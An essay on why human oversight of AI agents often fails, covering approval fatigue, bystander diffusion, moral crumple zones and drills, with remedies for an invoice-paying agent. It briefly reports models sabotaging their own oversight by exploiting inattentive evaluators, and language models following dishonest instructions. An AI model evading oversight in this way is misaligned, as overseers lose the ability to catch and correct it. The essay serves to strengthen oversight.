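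Riders have used the stop buttons in other escalator accidents around Boston. When an escalator at Back Bay station ran backward in 2021 and injured nine people, a passenger found and pressed the red stop button, according to CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned*. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a June 2026 accident in which passers-by stopped an escalator that had caught someone's loose clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt.

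The escalator at Davis station caught a second rider on July 31, and this time it was stopped within about two minutes. The person just ahead pressed the button, and the rider escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Afterward the transit authority repeated that "any member of the public can stop an escalator", according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). The authority's campaign about the buttons may have helped, but the passenger at Back Bay had acted without one.

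The accidents also differed in how obvious they were. At Back Bay people were falling and screaming. A man lying at the bottom of an escalator before dawn may have looked asleep or drunk, and the people who passed may not have been there at the same time. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore only one possible explanation. The passers-by may also not have recognized the danger or thought of the button.

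A faulty AI agent is more like the quiet accident, because its errors are easy to miss. A duplicate payment looks much like any other line on a dashboard. Knight Capital's system sent staff 97 emails about its error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. An alarm about the invoice agent should therefore include what is wrong, who should respond and which button to press.

The arithmetic behind naming someone is simple. If *n* people each act independently with probability *p*, then

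probability that someone acts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one named clerk responds to an alarm with probability 0.6, while each of five clerks who share the duty responds with probability 0.1. The probability that at least one of the five responds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, so the one clerk is the better safeguard. Nine such people would be needed to match that clerk. If each of the five also relaxes on seeing the others sit still, the probability that at least one responds falls below 0.41.

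The company can name one person who must respond without taking the halt button away from everyone else. If it names one clerk and the other four keep their button, the probability that at least one of them acts rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.9⁴, or 0.74. If the four become half as likely to act because somebody else is now in charge, the probability is still 0.67.

### Pilots who land anyway

Aviation shows that a clear duty and a working control may not be enough. A landing approach is unstable when the plane is, for example, too fast, too high or descending too steeply at a set point before the runway. The crew is then supposed to break off, climb and try again, which pilots call a go-around. As noted earlier, crews do so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis, which Perez cites.

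Experience is a more likely reason than diffusion of responsibility for flight crews continuing unstable approaches. Most of these approaches end in an ordinary landing, so crews learn from experience that they can usually continue. Diffusion of responsibility explains little here because there are only two pilots, they know who is in command, and they have trained to abort a landing.

Experience misleads the overseer of an invoice agent in the same way. Only 3.7 percent of alarms from the monitor described earlier are real. A clerk who ignores the first ten has a 69 percent chance (0.963¹⁰) of seeing no harm, which will make the clerk more confident about ignoring the eleventh. According to Perez, aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find difficult to ignore. Written criteria alone are not enough, because the pilots already had them.

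### One person blamed without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and its makers. Elish and Tim Hwang had earlier called such a person a "liability sponge".

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard these cases are to judge. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, along with Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had a working brake and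 therefore some control, but Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one and left that person to watch a car that nearly always drove itself well.

A company can test whether it has built a crumple zone by estimating how well a competent person would do in the role. The invoice agent makes about 8 errors a day. Suppose a superb clerk, with 72 seconds per invoice, catches 90 percent of them. The clerk still misses 0.8 a day, or 200 in a year of 250 working days, all approved under the clerk's name. It is fair to judge the clerk, like an agent's owner, on whether they took reasonable care, which here means catching a reasonable share of errors in the time allowed.

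Perez cites a warning from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price that designers have incentives to keep a person in the loop even if that person can't intervene effectively. The person's presence can reassure customers and regulators, and an investigation can end with that person instead of looking further. The company should therefore have someone who doesn't benefit from the overseer's presence also judge whether the overseer is effective.

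### Approval without examination

The largest body of evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from software development. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval by default before running many commands. Users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

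A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 percent of all commands. To measure attention, somebody has to insert a command the user should refuse.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid professional testers as they worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At one point, a vendor replaced the text of a single permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, as the testers' attention faded.

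Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a separate classifier model labels each action safe or unsafe. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Of the 116 it let through, the testers caught only 6, so requiring both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to just 89.6 percent, while interrupting the user throughout the day.

These results have limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify a change in the product's default setting. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than an engineer whose company's database is at stake. But data from real use are consistent with the results. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of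 those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other respects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62 percent of users have turned on that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9 percent of its steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

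Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and instead step in when something looks wrong. An interruption at least shows that someone was watching. The figures don't measure whether users interrupt the steps that most need it, and an interruption comes too late for an action that takes one second and can't be undone.

Danger is harder to spot when it is rare. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searched cluttered images for a target, as airport screeners do with luggage. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. This fits the gap between Anthropic's result and Yan's experiment, in which people blocked about 60 percent of an assistant's excessive actions. Yan's participants judged 18 actions, 7 of them excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers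 encountered only one dangerous command per session. The tasks and the people also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

Perez also points to a 2024 set of exercises in which models tried to sabotage their own oversight. They succeeded as much because the human evaluators grew inattentive and trusting as because the models were skillful. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong, and it gets stronger as the machine gets better.

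Companies often respond by adding a second approver, but this can add almost no protection. Suppose a manager who approves payments alone catches half of the bad ones. If the company adds a second manager, and each catches only 30 percent because they expect the other to look too, together they catch 51 percent (1 − 0.7²). To gain more, the company has to give the two managers different things to check, such as the price and the bank account.

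### How delegating changes the person who delegates

An agent can also make the person instructing it feel less responsible. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues report 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and could earn more by reporting a higher number than it showed. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a machine report it for them.

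| How people reported the die roll | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | About 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated most when they could delegate to a machine without explicitly telling it to lie. Someone who moves a slider toward "profit" can avoid thinking about what the machine will do to get it. The machines rarely prevented the cheating, and language models followed openly dishonest instructions much more often than human assistants did.

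The stakes were small and the lies had no visible victim, so the percentages won't carry over to a finance department. The pattern is still worrying because managers usually give agents goals. If the accounts payable manager tells the agent to "minimize cash paid out this quarter", the agent may dispute valid invoices. The manager never ordered the disputes, the engineer only entered the instruction, and the suppliers wait for their money. Responsibility is again spread across several people, although one of them gave the instruction that caused the harm.

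The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tested was an explicit ban on the specific dishonest act, placed in the user's instructions. General appeals to honesty worked less well. The invoice company could add "never dispute an invoice that matches its purchase order" to any goal about cash. It could also require managers to sign the goals they set, as they would a payment.

### Whether people can oversee these systems at all

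This evidence supports a broader criticism. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argued that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight these policies call for, such as noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes. Second, the policies create the impression that somebody is checking, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. On this view, bad oversight is worse than none, because without it the agency would have to defend the algorithm itself.

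Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both.

Researchers who are more hopeful about oversight have tried to say when it can work. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for an effective overseer. For the clerk who watches the invoice agent, they mean roughly this:

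- Causal power: the clerk has a control that really stops the payments.
- Epistemic access: the clerk can see the invoice and the purchase order, and not only the agent's summary.
- Self-control: the clerk is alert and free enough from distraction and pressure to act on a judgment.
- Fitting intentions: the clerk wants to prevent harm, and isn't simply trying to clear the queue.

Anthropic's testers arguably had the first two, since they could refuse the command and see its text. After 50 requests they had little of the third, and paid testers who want to finish a task may lack some of the fourth. Buying a better stop button or a clearer screen will not fix a lack of the third or fourth.

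Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person has to notice inadequate behavior and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. The medical studies described earlier found this only on some tasks.

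These replies turn Green's criticism into a test that a particular arrangement can pass or fail, rather than refuting it. Green also asks for evidence of that kind, so the remaining disagreement is about how many arrangements would pass. Green's examples mostly concern the hardest kinds of oversight, where an official must judge whether an algorithm is right about a person. Halting a payment agent takes much less judgment, so a clerk who reviews its decisions poorly may still be useful for stopping it.

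The invoice company can run the test itself by planting, say, 100 faulty payments and having software stop them before they reach the bank. If the clerk catches only 12, the company should set the agent's limits as if the clerk weren't there. Citing the clerk's presence as a reason to raise the limit from $5,000 to $25,000 would be the mistake Green describes.

### Remedies and their side effects

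First-aid instructors teach people to point at one bystander and tell that person to call an ambulance. A company can do the same by naming one overseer for each agent and each shift, with a deputy. If an alarm reaches both at once and each becomes less likely to respond, say with probability 0.35 instead of 0.6, the probability that at least one responds is 1 − 0.65², or 0.58, slightly worse than with the overseer alone. If the deputy is alerted only after the overseer has failed to answer for a minute, and is told so, the deputy knows that nobody else is dealing with the alarm. If each then responds with probability 0.6, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.4², or 0.84.

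That leaves 16 percent of alarms that neither answers. The company can have software pause the agent in those cases, once the deputy's minute has also passed. Using the earlier figures, the monitor raises about 12.5 false alarms and 0.475 real ones in a working year:

| Alarms that nobody answers | Number per year | Effect of pausing by default |
|---|---|---|
| False | 2.0 | Costs $2,000 each, or $4,000 in all |
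| Real | 0.076 | Limits a $200,000 loss to $12,000 plus the $2,000 pause, which saves about $14,000 a year on average |

Pausing by default makes sense for the invoice agent because a pause does so little harm. An agent that cools a reactor should instead default to the staged handover to a conventional controller. Perez goes further and argues that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself and only then call a person. This design doesn't depend on anyone paying attention in the first minutes, though someone still has to choose what triggers the stop.

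A default pause can also make people lazier. If clerks learn that the software will pause the agent anyway, they may stop answering, and needless pauses will become more common. Needless pauses are a less serious problem than ignored faults, and the company can see them in its records.

Asking for fewer approvals is sensible but not enough. In Anthropic's experiment, even people who had seen few requests refused only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. Reducing the number of requests might raise the share caught from 5 to 17 percent and still miss most of them. The company should have software block whatever a rule or classifier can recognize, and leave people the questions that require knowledge the software doesn't have. For instance, the manager could review the day's large payments as one list, with any new bank account or changed price marked.

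The 39 percent rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with a whole proposal than with a single step. It is weak evidence about safety, because a user may reject a safe plan out of preference. Making approval depend on checking the details would better ensure that someone has looked. For example, the manager could enter the amount owed from the purchase order before seeing the agent's figure, and the software would release the payment only if the two amounts match.

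Drills help most if they test whether staff will decide to act as well as whether the equipment works. Besides timing each step, the company can set off the alarm without warning and record who responds and whether they ask permission first. If a clerk leaves the decision to someone more senior, as a worker did at the Chevron refinery, the staff may not believe they have the authority that the policy gives them.

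Planted errors can also make the errors a reviewer sees less rare. Suppose a manager approves 60 large payments a day, and one in 3,000, or one every 50 days, is bad. Planting one error a day raises the rate to about one in 60. If the results of Wolfe and colleagues carry over from images to invoices, the manager will also catch more of the real errors. The manager should know that some errors are planted but not which ones. The manager should also treat every alarm as real, because anyone who assumes it is a drill may respond slowly.

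Finally, the company should measure how often people halt the agent when they ought to. A count of halts alone is as ambiguous as a count of overrides. The go-around finding is informative because it compares go-arounds with the approaches that required one. The invoice company could likewise divide the halts by the alarms that met its written criteria. If people halted the agent for 4 of 13 such alarms, the rate would be 31 percent. Thirteen alarms are too few for a precise rate, but staging one more each month would nearly double the number.

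The company should not set a target for the number of halts, because clerks could meet it by pausing the agent on quiet afternoons. It should record how many pauses happened by default because neither the named overseer nor the deputy answered. If that number rises from 2 in one year to 8 in the next, they are failing to answer more often. Before the company replaces them, it should find out whether they were asleep, afraid of blame or busy with other jobs.
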